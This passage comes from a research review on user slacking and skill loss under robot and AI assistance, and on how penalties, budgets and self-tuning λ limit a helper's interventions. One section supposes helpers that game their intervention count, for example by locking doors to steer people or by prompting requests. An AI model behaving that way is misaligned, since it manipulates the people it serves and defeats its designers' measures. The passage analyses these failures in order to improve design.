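Researchers call this reduction in effort slacking, which Reinkensmeyer (2026) defines in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* as automatic, slow, and occurring when movement error is small. There is better evidence that slacking happens than that it harms recovery. In one study that Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer cite, people with spinal cord injuries used 60 per cent less energy walking in a stiff gait robot than with therapists supporting them by hand. That result measures effort during training, not recovery, and Wolbrecht and colleagues also did not test whether their controller improved recovery.

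Some evidence links slacking to poorer recovery. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* cites an analysis by Casadio and Sanguineti in which patients who slacked more made smaller gains on a standard test of impairment. This is a correlation, and patients with less capacity to recover may also slack more. Reinkensmeyer knows of only two clinical trials in which robot therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. One used an early walking robot that did nothing to prevent slacking, and the other used a robot that moved patients' wrists while they stayed passive. Both results fit the hypothesis that slacking hinders recovery, though two trials are limited evidence.

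Less assistance isn't always better, because assistance lets people practise movements they couldn't otherwise complete, and practise them safely and more often. One stroke patient quoted by Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer asked, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?" But if the robot waits for the patient to start moving before it helps, the patient can do just enough to trigger it and then let it finish the movement. Engineers are still looking for better compromises, as in *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking in Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation*.

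### Users who stop steering

People also adapt when the help concerns steering. In shared control, a person and a program jointly direct a robot, and the program usually infers the person's goal from the way they steer. Most such programs assume that people steer as they would without assistance. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, tested this with 24 people who used arrow keys to move a very fast ball around a screen and pop bubbles. Each person played three versions:

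- the keys controlled the ball directly;
- the ball's velocity was the average of the player's command and the program's;
- the program steered alone and used the keys only to infer which bubble the player wanted.

Players popped more bubbles with each increase in assistance. When control was shared equally, the time they spent pressing keys didn't fall significantly, but many began aiming at clusters and left the fine steering to the program. When the program steered alone, they pressed the keys less. Ten players described pressing keys more or less at random, and eight described giving hardly any input.

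Random key presses contain no information about the player's goal, but the program still treats them as evidence of it. This does little damage in a game where every bubble is worth the same, but a wheelchair that made the same mistake when approaching two doors could take its user through the wrong one. A helper that discourages its user from steering can lose its main source of information about where the user wants to go.

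The assisted agent can also adapt by resisting its helper. In a second study, 30 passers-by guided a robot arm towards a cup while the program pulled it towards points with no cup beneath them. They still succeeded in 35 per cent of the first 120 attempts, and success rose slightly with practice over the whole study. Aronson and Short acknowledge that both tasks were simple, so people may find it harder to work out what a more complicated helper is doing.

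### Effort and skill after AI assistance

Several trials published in 2025 and 2026 measured what people could do after an AI assistant was taken away. The second of three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) is among the most careful. The researchers randomly assigned 667 US adults to solve fraction problems with or without an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5 language model. The assistant already had the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". Everyone first took a short test without help. After eleven practice problems, the assistant was removed and everyone solved three more problems alone.

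Among the 585 people in the final analysis, those given the assistant solved 71 per cent of the last three problems, against 77 per cent in the control group. The effect size was −0.20 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.36 to −0.03). The assistant group also skipped more problems, 10 per cent against 7, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The first experiment had found a larger effect of −0.45, but it excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and weak participants with the assistant could pass that check by copying answers. The second experiment based its exclusions on the initial test instead. It also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions that disappeared before the last three problems, so that both groups lost something from the screen. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found an effect of −0.42 and a significant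 increase in skipping.

In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the people with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65 per cent of the problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints or clarification. But people chose how to use the assistant, and their choice seems to have reflected other differences between them. Those who said they had not used it solved 89 per cent, far more than the control group, although both groups had worked essentially without help. Asking for answers may therefore explain only part of the 11-point gap.

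Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder and asking for the next answer becomes more attractive. In the model of the arm and the robot, this would mean that help raises c, the cost of effort. The experiments didn't measure this process. Each lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately, and the control group had practised on problems that many people in the other group had handed over. The results could therefore reflect missed practice rather than a loss of existing skill. Payment also didn't depend on correct answers, so participants had little reason to try beyond being asked to.

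*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, which varied the points deducted for getting help. It analysed data from 124 people, randomly assigned to three groups, who arranged objects in order according to logical clues. For 20 minutes, two of the groups could ask where an object belonged, losing 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in the other. A correct solution earned 1 point. The 0.1-point group made 6.67 requests on average, and the 0.18-point group made 3.33. All three groups later worked without help. Compared with their performance before the help phase, people who had never had help placed 1.95 more objects correctly per minute, the 0.18-point group placed 1.66 more, and the 0.1-point group placed 1.32 more.

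The feedback loop predicts this order, but the evidence is weak. The difference in requests, and the difference in gains between cheap help and none, were significant only on a lenient one-sided test at the 10 per cent level. All three groups were about equally accurate at the end, and the group with cheap help differed mainly in being slower. In a further analysis, the share of time that people spent working before asking for help predicted their improvement, while the number of requests did not, so asking often may do little harm to someone who makes a serious attempt first.

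Other studies have found both higher and lower test scores after people used AI help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several trials, including some with tutors that give away answers. In one trial, professional programmers who learned a new software library with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later quiz. In another, students with access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a supervised test taken without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. In a third, people who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the control group on a surprise test after 45 days.

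Evidence about long-term loss of an established skill is thinner. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) discusses a study of doctors performing colonoscopies without AI. They found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Other things may have changed over the same period, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of AI. According to the paper, the recent randomised trials don't by themselves establish lasting skill loss either.

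### When is delegation what the person wants?

People often hand over a task because they don't want to do it. Someone who asks a robot to unload the dishwasher usually doesn't want to get better at unloading dishwashers, and would be annoyed if the robot deliberately left half the plates for them. Even a real loss of skill can be worth accepting if the helper is reliable and the time saved is valuable. If we counted every drop in a person's effort as harm, we would have to call most useful tools harmful.

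Fan distinguishes people using a skill they already have from people still learning one. The distinction depends on the task as well as the person, so an experienced programmer is still a learner when using an unfamiliar library. Lost practice probably matters most for learners, though established skills can also fade, and not every learner wants to finish learning.

Taking the helper away gives more direct evidence of whether the person has lost skill. If they return to their earlier level at once, only their effort had changed. If they need a few sessions to recover, they did lose some skill, though the loss may be acceptable. The test also needs a comparison group that worked without help throughout, because a learner who returns to their old level may still have missed the improvement that practice would have brought.

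It is harder to establish whether the person chose to do less. Slacking in Reinkensmeyer's sense is automatic, so reduced effort by itself isn't enough to show that the person preferred it. Secoli and colleagues' patients were trying to follow the target as accurately as possible, and a beep was enough to restore their effort, which suggests that they hadn't decided to let the robot lift more. One could test for deliberate delegation by telling people that the help will end next week. People who delegated on purpose and expect to need the skill should start practising, but those who became dependent without deciding to may not realise that they need to.

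People also need a reasonably accurate idea of what they are giving up. In the puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues predicted participants' later performance from their performance during the help phase, and overestimated it for those who had used the AI. A person who judges their own ability by their assisted results could make the same mistake and agree to delegate more than they would otherwise want.

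A stroke patient might use the same robotic arm support for therapy and for eating lunch. The purpose of therapy is to have the patient do some of the lifting, but at lunch the robot can carry the whole arm, since the goal is to get the spoon to the mouth. A success reward based on where the hand ends up would train the robot to behave the same way in both cases.

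## What does a penalty for intervening change, and how large should it be?

A designer can make the robot treat therapy and lunch differently by subtracting a penalty from its reward each time it intervenes, either a fixed amount λ or λ times the size of the intervention. With a large λ in therapy, the robot would lift only when lifting helps substantially, while with λ near zero at lunch, it would carry the whole arm. Interface designers have long weighed the benefit of unrequested help against the disruption it causes. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) does this for LookOut, a program for scheduling meetings. The same trade-off appears in *PASK* (2026), where a proactive assistant's objective is the value of its help minus λ times a penalty for intruding, summed over time.

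### The rule for a single decision

Let V be the worth of a success, p₁ the probability of success with an intervention, and p₀ the probability without it. Intervening has an expected reward of p₁V − λ, and holding back has an expected reward of p₀V. The helper does better by intervening only when

(p₁ − p₀)V > λ

If a success is worth 10 points and the penalty λ is 2, an intervention must raise the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points to increase the helper's expected reward. Only the ratio of λ to the reward for success, V, matters, so a penalty of 2 rules out every intervention when success earns 1 point but has almost no effect when it earns 1,000.

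Without a penalty, the helper acts on any gain, however small, and has no reason to avoid help that makes no difference. With even a tiny penalty λ, needless help lowers the helper's reward. A larger λ also prevents some useful help, and the designer has to decide how much useful help to give up.

The helper has to estimate both probabilities, averaging over whatever it doesn't know. Suppose opening a door raises a walker's chance of success by 40 percentage points if the walker wants to go through it, and by nothing otherwise. A helper that thinks there is a 50 per cent chance the walker wants to go through expects a gain of 20 points. With V = 1 and λ = 0.25, it leaves the door shut, while a helper that knows the walker wants to go through opens it. The penalty therefore gives the helper a reason to find out where the walker is going, since without a penalty it could open every door.

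### Why the penalty changes the best policy

The potential-based bonuses of Ng and colleagues, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), leave the best policy unchanged, but an intervention penalty can change it. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. The bonuses lower the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so if helping was better than waiting before, it still is. The penalty lowers only the value of helping, so it can make waiting the better choice.

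If the state includes the number of interventions so far, n, and the potential Φ is set to −λn, then without discounting each intervention brings a bonus of −λ, just as a penalty would. These bonuses cancel over a run only if the potential is zero when the run ends, so the final step would have to add a bonus of λn. An intervention penalty omits that final bonus, so its total over the run is −λn.

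Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses that weren't potential-based. In a typical case, an agent circles back to collect the same bonus repeatedly. A designer could cause a similar problem by rewarding a helper for every step on which it doesn't intervene. The helper would then earn more from a hundred-step walk than from a ten-step one, so it would gain by leaving the walker lost. Penalising each intervention instead avoids this problem.

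### When one intervention affects the next

A helper that acts repeatedly has to consider how helping now will change the need for help later. It should intervene when Q(s, help) − Q(s, wait) > λ, where λ is the penalty for the present intervention and both Q-values already include the penalties for later ones.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, split this value into the chance of success and the expected number of interventions. If we ignore discounting and set V to 1, help is worth giving when

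Δp > λ × ΔM

where Δp is the increase in the chance of eventual success and ΔM is the increase in the expected total number of interventions. Suppose correcting a walker's turn now raises its chance of arriving by 0.15. Without the correction, the helper expects to intervene 0.9 times later, and with it only 0.5 times. The correction therefore raises the total from 0.9 to 1.5, so ΔM is 0.6, and the correction is worthwhile for any λ below 0.25. A helper that ignored the later savings would stop making it once λ reached 0.15.

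If help now saves more than one later intervention, ΔM is negative, and help that also raises the chance of success is worth giving at any λ. Min and colleagues' published algorithm compares λ with Δp/ΔM even when ΔM is negative, so the helper could fail to give such help. Their definition of ΔM also weights each count of interventions by a probability of success, which doesn't seem to follow from how they split the value.

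Their experiment shows why the later steps matter. A weaker language model attempted simulated household tasks with ambiguous instructions, and each intervention let a stronger model take one step for it. One comparison method intervened whenever the predicted chance of success was low. The stronger model's step raised that chance briefly, but it fell again when the weaker model resumed, triggering another intervention. This method succeeded on 42.5 per cent of the harder tasks with an average of 1.8 interventions per task, while intervening at random succeeded on 47.5 per cent with an average of 1.1.

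A helper trained to take later steps into account reached a success rate of 62.5 per cent with 1.0 intervention per task. The success rate was 30 per cent for the weaker model alone and 67.5 per cent when the stronger model acted at every step, which took 7.8 interventions per task. With 40 test tasks, each success rate has a standard error of about 8 points, and the trained helper's lead over random intervention is six tasks.

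### How wide is the workable range?

In the three-policy example, the chance of present success was 0.60 with no help, 0.80 with hints and 0.95 with takeover. Suppose hinting takes one intervention and takeover takes five. Subtracting the penalties gives these rewards:

| λ | Nothing | Hints | Takeover | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | Takeover |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.85 | Takeover |
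| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 | Hints |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.20 | Hints |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.30 | Nothing |

Hinting beats takeover when 0.80 − λ > 0.95 − 5λ, or λ > 0.0375. It beats doing nothing when 0.80 − λ > 0.60, or λ < 0.20. The helper therefore hints when λ is between 0.0375 and 0.20. Above 0.20 it does nothing, and the designer gets no benefit from the helper.

The upper limit is more than five times the lower one, so a designer could choose λ roughly and still get hints. This depends on the first intervention doing much more good than the later ones. The hint adds 0.20 to the chance of success, while the four extra interventions in a takeover add an average of 0.0375. If hinting took three interventions instead of one, it would beat takeover only for λ above 0.075 and beat doing nothing only for λ below 0.067. No penalty could then make hinting the best policy, and as λ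 rose past 0.07 the helper would switch directly from taking over to doing nothing. If takeover needed one intervention, it would beat hinting at every λ.

People also differ in how much they gain from help. With the same numbers of interventions, the range moves like this:

| Assisted agent | Alone | With hints | With takeover | Hints win for λ between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.0175 and 0.08 |
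| As in the example | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.0375 and 0.20 |
| Weaker | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.125 and 0.25 |

The ranges for the stronger and weaker agents don't overlap. With λ at 0.10, the helper leaves the stronger agent alone, gives hints to the middle one and takes over from the weaker one. That may be reasonable at lunch, but it is a poor result if the weaker agent most needs practice. An agent that stops trying moves towards the weaker agent's row, so a penalty that produced hints at the start of training may later allow takeover.

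The penalty contains no term for what the agent can do afterwards. It favours hinting over takeover here only because takeover, which harms the agent's later ability, also requires more interventions. The penalty therefore works only if the number of interventions is a good measure of what the designer wants to limit.

### The wall that took a penalty to open

Two experiments from 2021 tested penalties of this kind in small simulated environments. One used the grid in which a helper could open a shortcut through a wall. Keurulainen and colleagues subtracted 1 point for opening the wall and 1 for each step the walker took, and added 1 for arriving. A shortcut was therefore worth opening only if it saved more than one step on average.

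The best possible return was −4.47, and the best learned helpers came within 0.12 points of it. A helper that received the walker's true destination reached −4.48, so most of that gap probably came from misjudging where the walker was going.

The paper reports no run without the penalty, but its figures are enough to work out the result. Removing the 1-point penalty raises the return for always opening the wall from −5.19 to −4.19. An extra opening can't lengthen the shortest route, so without a penalty no policy can beat opening the wall every time. The helper would then have no use for the earlier walks, and the differences between the trained versions should disappear.

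We can also estimate how much unneeded help the penalty prevents. On a grid without diagonal moves, any two routes between the same cells differ by an even number of steps. A shortcut therefore saves either nothing or at least two steps, so a penalty of 1 never makes a fully informed helper withhold a useful one. The walker then does as well as it would with the wall always open, scoring −4.19 before the penalty. The best possible return after the penalty is −4.47. The difference of 0.28 must come from penalties, so the best policy opens the wall in about 28 per cent of layouts. With the wall always closed the return was −5.85, so each of these openings saves about six steps on average. A helper that always opened the wall would also open it in the other 72 per cent of layouts, where it isn't needed.

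For a fully informed helper, then, the best policy would have been the same at any penalty between 0 and 2. An uncertain helper is more sensitive to the size of the penalty. If a shortcut saves two steps on the way to only one of four equally likely destinations, it saves half a step on average, so this helper would open the wall at a penalty of 0.4 but not at 1. Whether the needless openings do harm depends on what the wall is for, and it has no purpose in the grid.

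### Fixed penalties and budgets

In the other 2021 experiment, Tan, Koleczek and colleagues tried to improve a simulated pilot's results without taking away more control than necessary (*On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*). At each step, a copilot observed the situation and the pilot's chosen action, then either let the action through or replaced it. Each replacement counted as an intervention.

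The researchers illustrated the effect of the penalty λ on a small grid where reaching the target earned 10 points and entering water lost 10. Movement was slightly unreliable, and the simulated person followed a fixed, imperfect route. They trained a helper at each of six values of λ: 3, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. At the high penalties, the helper intervened only where the person was about to walk into the water. As the penalty fell, it intervened in more cells and also guided the person towards the target.

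This follows from the rule for many steps. Avoiding the water prevents a loss of 10 points, far more than any of the penalties. Shortening the route only makes the target reward arrive sooner. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, arriving on the fourth step instead of the sixth raises the reward's present value from 5.9 to 7.3. That gain of about 1.4 would justify a single correction at a penalty of 1 but not at 2.

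For larger tasks, Tan and colleagues compared three ways to limit the copilot. With r as the ordinary reward for a step, the penalty method uses

reward = r − λ if the copilot overrides the pilot, and r otherwise

The budget method allows b interventions in an episode. The copilot observes how many remain, and each override uses one up. After that the pilot's actions always go through, and the reward becomes

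reward = r − λ if the copilot tries to override with b = 0, and r otherwise

In this version λ only discourages futile attempts, because the budget already prevents further interventions. The third method adjusts λ during training to meet a target rate of intervention.

The researchers tested all three on Lunar Lander, a game in which the pilot has to land a spacecraft gently in a marked zone. One simulated pilot did nothing, one often repeated its last action, one sometimes acted at random, and one only steered sideways towards the zone. For every setting, Tan and colleagues trained ten copilots and tested each on 100 episodes. They also tested a randomly erring pilot on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*

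The fixed penalty generally gave the best return for a given rate of intervention. In the Mario game it came close to the best achievable return while overriding the pilot on 21 per cent of steps. It usually beat an earlier method by Reddy, Dragan and Levine, which has no penalty and overrides any pilot action worth less than a set fraction of the best action's value.

The budget method did badly with the pilot that repeated its actions, because that pilot took much longer to finish. A budget of 100 interventions covers a third of a 300-step episode but only a tenth of a 1,000-step one. The fixed penalty, λ, doesn't run out as a budget does, but Tan and colleagues had to try 13 values of it on Lunar Lander, from 0 to 50, and 8 on Mario. They concluded that choosing λ requires a good understanding of the game's reward. No people took part in these tests, so the results don't show whether anyone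 would have been happier with fewer interventions.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

A designer may find it easier to choose how often the copilot should intervene than to choose λ. Tan and colleagues therefore wrote the problem as maximising total reward while keeping the expected number of interventions at or below c. The standard method, a Lagrangian, turns the limit into a penalty:

maximise over policies, and minimise over λ ≥ 0, the expected value of Σr + λ(c − ΣI)

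Here I is 1 on steps with an intervention and 0 otherwise. Minimising over λ raises the penalty when the copilot exceeds the limit, because c − ΣI is then negative, and lowers it towards zero when the copilot stays below the limit. In the ideal solution, λ is just large enough to enforce the limit.

To adjust λ at every step, the researchers replaced c with a target rate per step, c′, and used

λ ← λ − α(c′ − I)

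where α sets the size of the adjustment. With c′ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, 30 interventions in 100 steps raise λ by 0.20, while 5 interventions lower it by 0.05.

This limits the average number of interventions, which can produce different behaviour from a cap on each episode. Suppose the limit in the three-policy example is three interventions. Under a cap, the helper can't complete a takeover that needs five, so it hints. Under an average limit, it can hint in half the episodes and take over in the other half, with λ staying near 0.0375. Its present success is then 0.875 instead of 0.80, but the sum of present and later success falls from 1.55 to 1.50.

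The self-adjusting method produced high returns and high rates of intervention at every setting. Even with target rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, pilots did far better than they did unassisted. Tan and colleagues acknowledged that the method can't serve users who want very little help, because it encourages the copilot to intervene when its intervention rate is below the target, and because the copilot still intervenes whenever the benefit exceeds the penalty.

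The encouragement explanation doesn't fit the update rule well. When the rate is below c′, λ falls, but this only makes the penalty for intervening smaller. The copilot receives a reward for intervening only if λ becomes negative, because subtracting a negative number adds to the reward. The Lagrangian rules this out by requiring λ ≥ 0, but the published algorithm has no step that enforces the requirement. As written, it could take λ from 0.03 to −0.02 over the hundred steps with 5 interventions. The copilot would then be rewarded 0.02 for every override, which would push its intervention rate up toward the target. Replacing any negative λ with zero after each update prevents this.

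Even a negative λ could only raise the copilot's intervention rate towards the target c′, because once the rate exceeds c′ the update starts raising λ again. A negative λ therefore can't explain a copilot whose rate stays above the target. When c′ = 0, the update reduces to λ ← λ + αI, and because the rate I can't be negative, λ can never fall.

The other explanation is more convincing, since a copilot will keep intervening while λ is smaller than what it gains by doing so. But at c′ = 0, λ should keep growing until the interventions stop. The most likely reason they didn't stop is that training ended too early. The paper lists no separate value for α, and a small one would make λ grow slowly. The Lunar Lander copilots also learned from a store of 50,000 past steps. The algorithm subtracts λ when a step happens, so stored steps may have kept older, smaller penalties. The copilot's behaviour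 would then have lagged behind the current λ. Neither possibility is established, but both would make the copilot intervene too often at low targets.

Min and colleagues found a way to choose λ for a given budget without retraining the helper for each value they tried. They collected runs in which the stronger model intervened at random, and used these to estimate how each state leads to the next. For any λ, they could then calculate the best policy and its expected number of interventions, usually in minutes. They adjusted λ until that number met the budget, then trained a helper to imitate the resulting policy.

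The calculation matched the helper's behaviour when λ was high, correctly predicting 0.4 interventions per task. At the lowest λ it predicted 1.1, but the helper made 2.2. The paper attributes the low success rate at the highest λ to frequent interventions that put the weaker model in unfamiliar situations. But that setting had the fewest interventions, so a simpler explanation is that the helper gave too little help.

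### Penalising a language model for unwanted interruptions

All these penalties apply whether or not the intervention was useful. *Pulse* (Zhuang, Liang and Ren, 2026) instead penalised only mistaken interventions. Its helper is a language model that stores a user's preferences and watches another language model carry out tasks such as booking a hotel. At each point, the helper can stay silent, add information, or block a pending action so that the other model reconsiders. During training, the helper earned 1 point for a correct choice, lost 1 for blocking wrongly, and earned nothing for other mistakes.

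The penalty for wrong blocks raises the threshold for blocking. Suppose the helper either blocks or stays silent, and exactly one of these is correct. If p is the probability that blocking is correct, silence has an expected reward of 1 − p. Without the penalty, blocking has an expected reward of p, so the helper should block when p is above one half. With the penalty, blocking has an expected reward of p − (1 − p), so the helper should block only when p is above two thirds.

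The researchers compared the untrained helper with versions trained with and without the penalty:

| Helper | Times it blocked an action | Share correct | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 494 | 75.1% | 371 | 123 |
| Trained without the penalty | 557 | 68.4% | 381 | 176 |
| Trained with the penalty | 346 | 81.2% | 281 | 65 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published totals and percentages. Training without a penalty added far more wrong blocks than correct ones. The penalty removed about 111 wrong blocks and about 100 correct ones. The assisted model still did better overall with the penalty, completing 71.9 per cent of the requirements on one set of tasks, compared with 69.2 per cent without it. On a second set, its score rose from 43.8 to 46.4 per cent. The lost correct blocks apparently mattered less than the disruption the penalty avoided,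 at least when the assisted agent was a language model.

A helper can also be too quiet. In *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to decide when to join a group conversation. After training on examples, the models missed about half of the occasions when they should have spoken. The researchers then used reinforcement learning with a reward that penalised missed opportunities and false interruptions by different amounts, and the models missed only about a fifth of those occasions. Penalising only false interruptions would probably have made the models even quieter than they were before reinforcement learning.

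Penalising only mistaken interventions requires someone to judge which ones were mistaken. In simulated training tasks, the designer can arrange for the answer to be known, as with the unneeded help in *Smart Help*. Outside a simulation, someone has to find out what would have happened without the help, which is difficult. Penalising every intervention avoids this difficulty but also discourages useful interventions. Designers of language-model tutors also have to choose between penalising only mistakes and penalising all help.

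### What would the user pay to avoid an interruption?

λ can also represent how much success a user would give up to avoid one interruption. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, applied this to the questions that language-model assistants ask during customer-service tasks. They didn't train the assistants with a penalty. Instead, they capped the number of questions and measured the effect on task reward and on the user's attention. Each question had an attention cost of one to three units, depending on how hard it was to read and how unnecessary it was.

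Across eight models, caps of one, two and three questions reduced the attention cost by 73, 52 and 36 per cent, and lowered task reward by 7.1, 4.0 and 2.8 points out of 100. The assistants kept 86 to 94 per cent of their total reward, but they would have earned much of that without asking anything. They kept only 49, 71 and 80 per cent of the benefit that questions added.

Questions after the third added about 1.8 points of reward out of 100 per unit of attention. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, the break-even λ is therefore about 0.02. A cap of three questions is better for a user who would give up more than 2 points to save a unit of attention, while a more patient user would do better to let the assistant ask freely. Instructing the assistants to ask sparingly reduced the attention they used by only 16 per cent.

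The best cap on questions also depended on how well the assistant asked them. With λ at 0.03, the three models that gained most from their questions did best with two or three, and the other five did best with one. The simulated users gave details only when asked, which makes questions more valuable than they would be with someone who explains everything at the start. Zhang and colleagues don't recommend a single λ, because people value their attention differently and the designer won't know in advance how much.

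## How can the penalty itself be badly measured?

An intervention penalty is λ times some measure of intervention, such as the number of acts or the size of a correction. That measure is a second proxy, standing in for whatever makes intervening too much bad, which may be lost practice, lost control or annoyance. A helper can lower the measure without reducing any of these harms.

In the three-policy example, hinting could score highest only because takeover needed more acts. But a tutor can take over in a single act by sending the complete answer, and then no per-act penalty λ makes hinting the best policy. The helper takes over until λ passes 0.35, and above that it does nothing.

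One fix is to penalize different acts differently. Min and colleagues describe how to extend their method to several types of intervention, each with its own cost and budget. In the example, a penalty of 0.05 for a hint and 0.30 for a complete answer leaves a reward of 0.75 for hinting, 0.65 for takeover and 0.60 for doing nothing. Someone then has to sort the acts into types, and a long hint that omits only the last line of the answer might still get the smaller penalty for a hint.

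### Getting round the count

A helper can also make fewer interventions by acting early. Suppose a walker is heading for one of two destinations, and 40 per cent of walkers arrive without help. The helper can nudge the walker once, at the first fork, towards the likelier destination, which is right 70 per cent of the time. Or it can wait until the destination is clear and then make three corrections, which gets 95 per cent of walkers to the right place. With a penalty of λ per intervention, guessing early earns 0.70 − λ and waiting earns 0.95 − 3λ, so guessing earns more once λ exceeds 0.125. At λ = 0.15, the helper therefore intervenes less but sends 30 per cent of walkers to the wrong place. Acting early often helps, since a small problem is easier to fix than a large one, but the helper usually knows least about the goal at the start.

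A helper can also avoid the penalty by changing people's surroundings instead of overriding their actions. Tan and colleagues could measure intervention by counting replaced actions, because their copilot could intervene in no other way. A household robot has other ways to influence people. If it locks four of a building's five doors overnight, everyone has to leave by the fifth the next morning, but the robot has replaced nobody's actions. The designer could also count changes to the surroundings, but would then have to decide which ones matter, so that the robot isn't penalized for harmless changes such as watering the plants.

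A penalty can also stop easy help that the person wanted. If opening a jar raises a cook's chance of finishing dinner from 0.95 to 1, a helper with λ = 0.10 leaves the jar shut even when the cook has asked for it to be opened. The designer could waive the penalty for requested help, but the helper would then gain by prompting requests, for example by putting the jars on a high shelf.

### Does more help mean more unwelcome help?

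If the number of interventions measured how unwelcome they are, people would like unrequested help less the more of it they received. In *Perceptions of the Helpfulness of Unexpected Agent Assistance* (2022), Candon, Hsu and colleagues studied how 186 players of a *Space Invaders* game judged such help. Each player scored points for enemies shot on the left of the screen, and a computer-controlled partner scored for those on the right. Nobody told the players that the partner might help. In one game, the partner crossed over twice to shoot the player's enemies before finishing its own. In the other, it crossed over only after finishing.

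Players' ratings of how helpful the partner was had no significant correlation with the number of enemies it shot for them (r = −0.06, p = 0.29), and didn't correlate with their final scores either. The ratings did vary with when the partner helped. On a seven-point scale, players gave the late helper 4.64 for helpfulness and 2.77 for annoyance, and the early helper 4.23 for helpfulness and 3.61 for annoyance. The difference in helpfulness came mainly from players who met the early helper first.

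This is decent evidence that the amount of help is a poor measure of how people receive it. It is weaker evidence about the number of interventions, because the early helper came twice and the late one once, so players may have disliked the second visit rather than the timing. The partner also matched its shooting speed to the player's, which may have made the amount of help too similar across games to show a correlation. The researchers excluded 174 of their 360 recruits, mostly because slow connections had prevented the partner from helping as intended.

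A count of help taken from a log can also differ from what the players report. In the early-help game, 129 players shot at least one of the partner's enemies, which the log records as help. When asked whether they had helped, 83 of them said yes, 35 said no and 11 weren't sure.

### Penalising the size of a correction

Counting interventions also treats a slight correction and a complete reversal alike. *Dreaming to Assist* (DeCastro, Silva and colleagues, 2024) instead penalises the size of each correction. Its helper adds its own steering and acceleration, each between −1 and 1, to those of a driver in a simulated racing car. The penalty at each step is the L2 norm of the correction, √(steering² + acceleration²), so adding 0.3 of steering and 0.4 of acceleration gives a penalty of 0.5.

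Leaving the norm unsquared favours rare corrections. Suppose a correction of size x brings a benefit of 0.1x. With a squared penalty, the helper maximises 0.1x − x², and the best x is 0.05, so it nudges the driver slightly all the time. With an unsquared penalty, it maximises 0.1x − x, and the best x is zero. The helper corrects only when each unit of correction brings a benefit of more than 1.

The researchers compared this helper with one that didn't infer whether the driver meant to overtake or stay behind, and had no reward for serving that intention. On a section of track with a hairpin bend, the results for the weaker simulated drivers were:

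| | Average size of correction | Change in distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Infers intention, driver wants to overtake | 0.7 | +72 m |
| Infers intention, driver wants to stay behind | 0.4 | +61 m |
| Comparison helper, driver wants to overtake | 0.2 | −11 m |
| Comparison helper, driver wants to stay behind | 0.1 | −21 m |

The helper that intervened more was also more useful, although results varied widely between drivers. A designer who chose the helper with smaller corrections would have chosen the less useful one. The average correction of 0.7 is about half the maximum of √2 (about 1.41). It could come from full corrections half the time or half-size corrections all the time, so it doesn't show whether the penalty made interventions rare. The two helpers also had different rewards for serving the driver's intention, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

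The penalty did not stop the helper from interfering with drivers who needed no help. Assistance worsened progress, speed and collisions for nearly perfect drivers who wanted to overtake. All the drivers in these tests were simulated. The 48 people in the project drove without the helper, so the researchers could see how people race.

A small correction, with a small penalty, can also have a large effect. One of the test sections is a 370-metre straight, where turning a car by one degree at the start moves it more than 6 metres sideways by the end, unless the driver steers back. That can decide which side the car passes an opponent on. The penalty is also the same whether the helper pushes the driver towards their preferred side or away from it, which is why the researchers needed the separate reward for the driver's intention.

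Designers can limit the size of a helper's correction instead of penalising it. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a system for remotely operating robots that multiplies the copilot's correction by a fixed factor α before adding it to the operator's command. A small α keeps the operator's command dominant, but a limit alone gives the copilot no reason to make corrections smaller than the limit.

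### Penalising only needless help

The household helper in *Smart Help* gains 20 from needed help and loses a net 10 from needless help, so finishing a goal is worthwhile whenever the probability that help is needed exceeds one third. The penalty therefore justifies only moderate caution. The helper also loses 20 if the whole task remains unfinished, which gives it another reason to help.

The penalty's effect depended heavily on when it was added during training. The main version of the helper trained for 840 rounds without the penalty, then for 240 more with it. Other versions had the penalty from the start or never had it. A simpler version received no separate estimates of the agent's goal and abilities.

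| Training | Tasks completed | Helped when needed | Necessity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, 1,080 rounds | 48.8% | 49.6% | 0.455 |
| Penalty for the last 240 rounds | 48.3% | 50.6% | 0.498 |
| No penalty, 840 rounds | 41.9% | 41.2% | 0.408 |
| Penalty from the start, 840 rounds | 18.1% | 20.0% | 0.193 |
| Simpler helper, no penalty | 26.7% | 31.5% | 0.149 |
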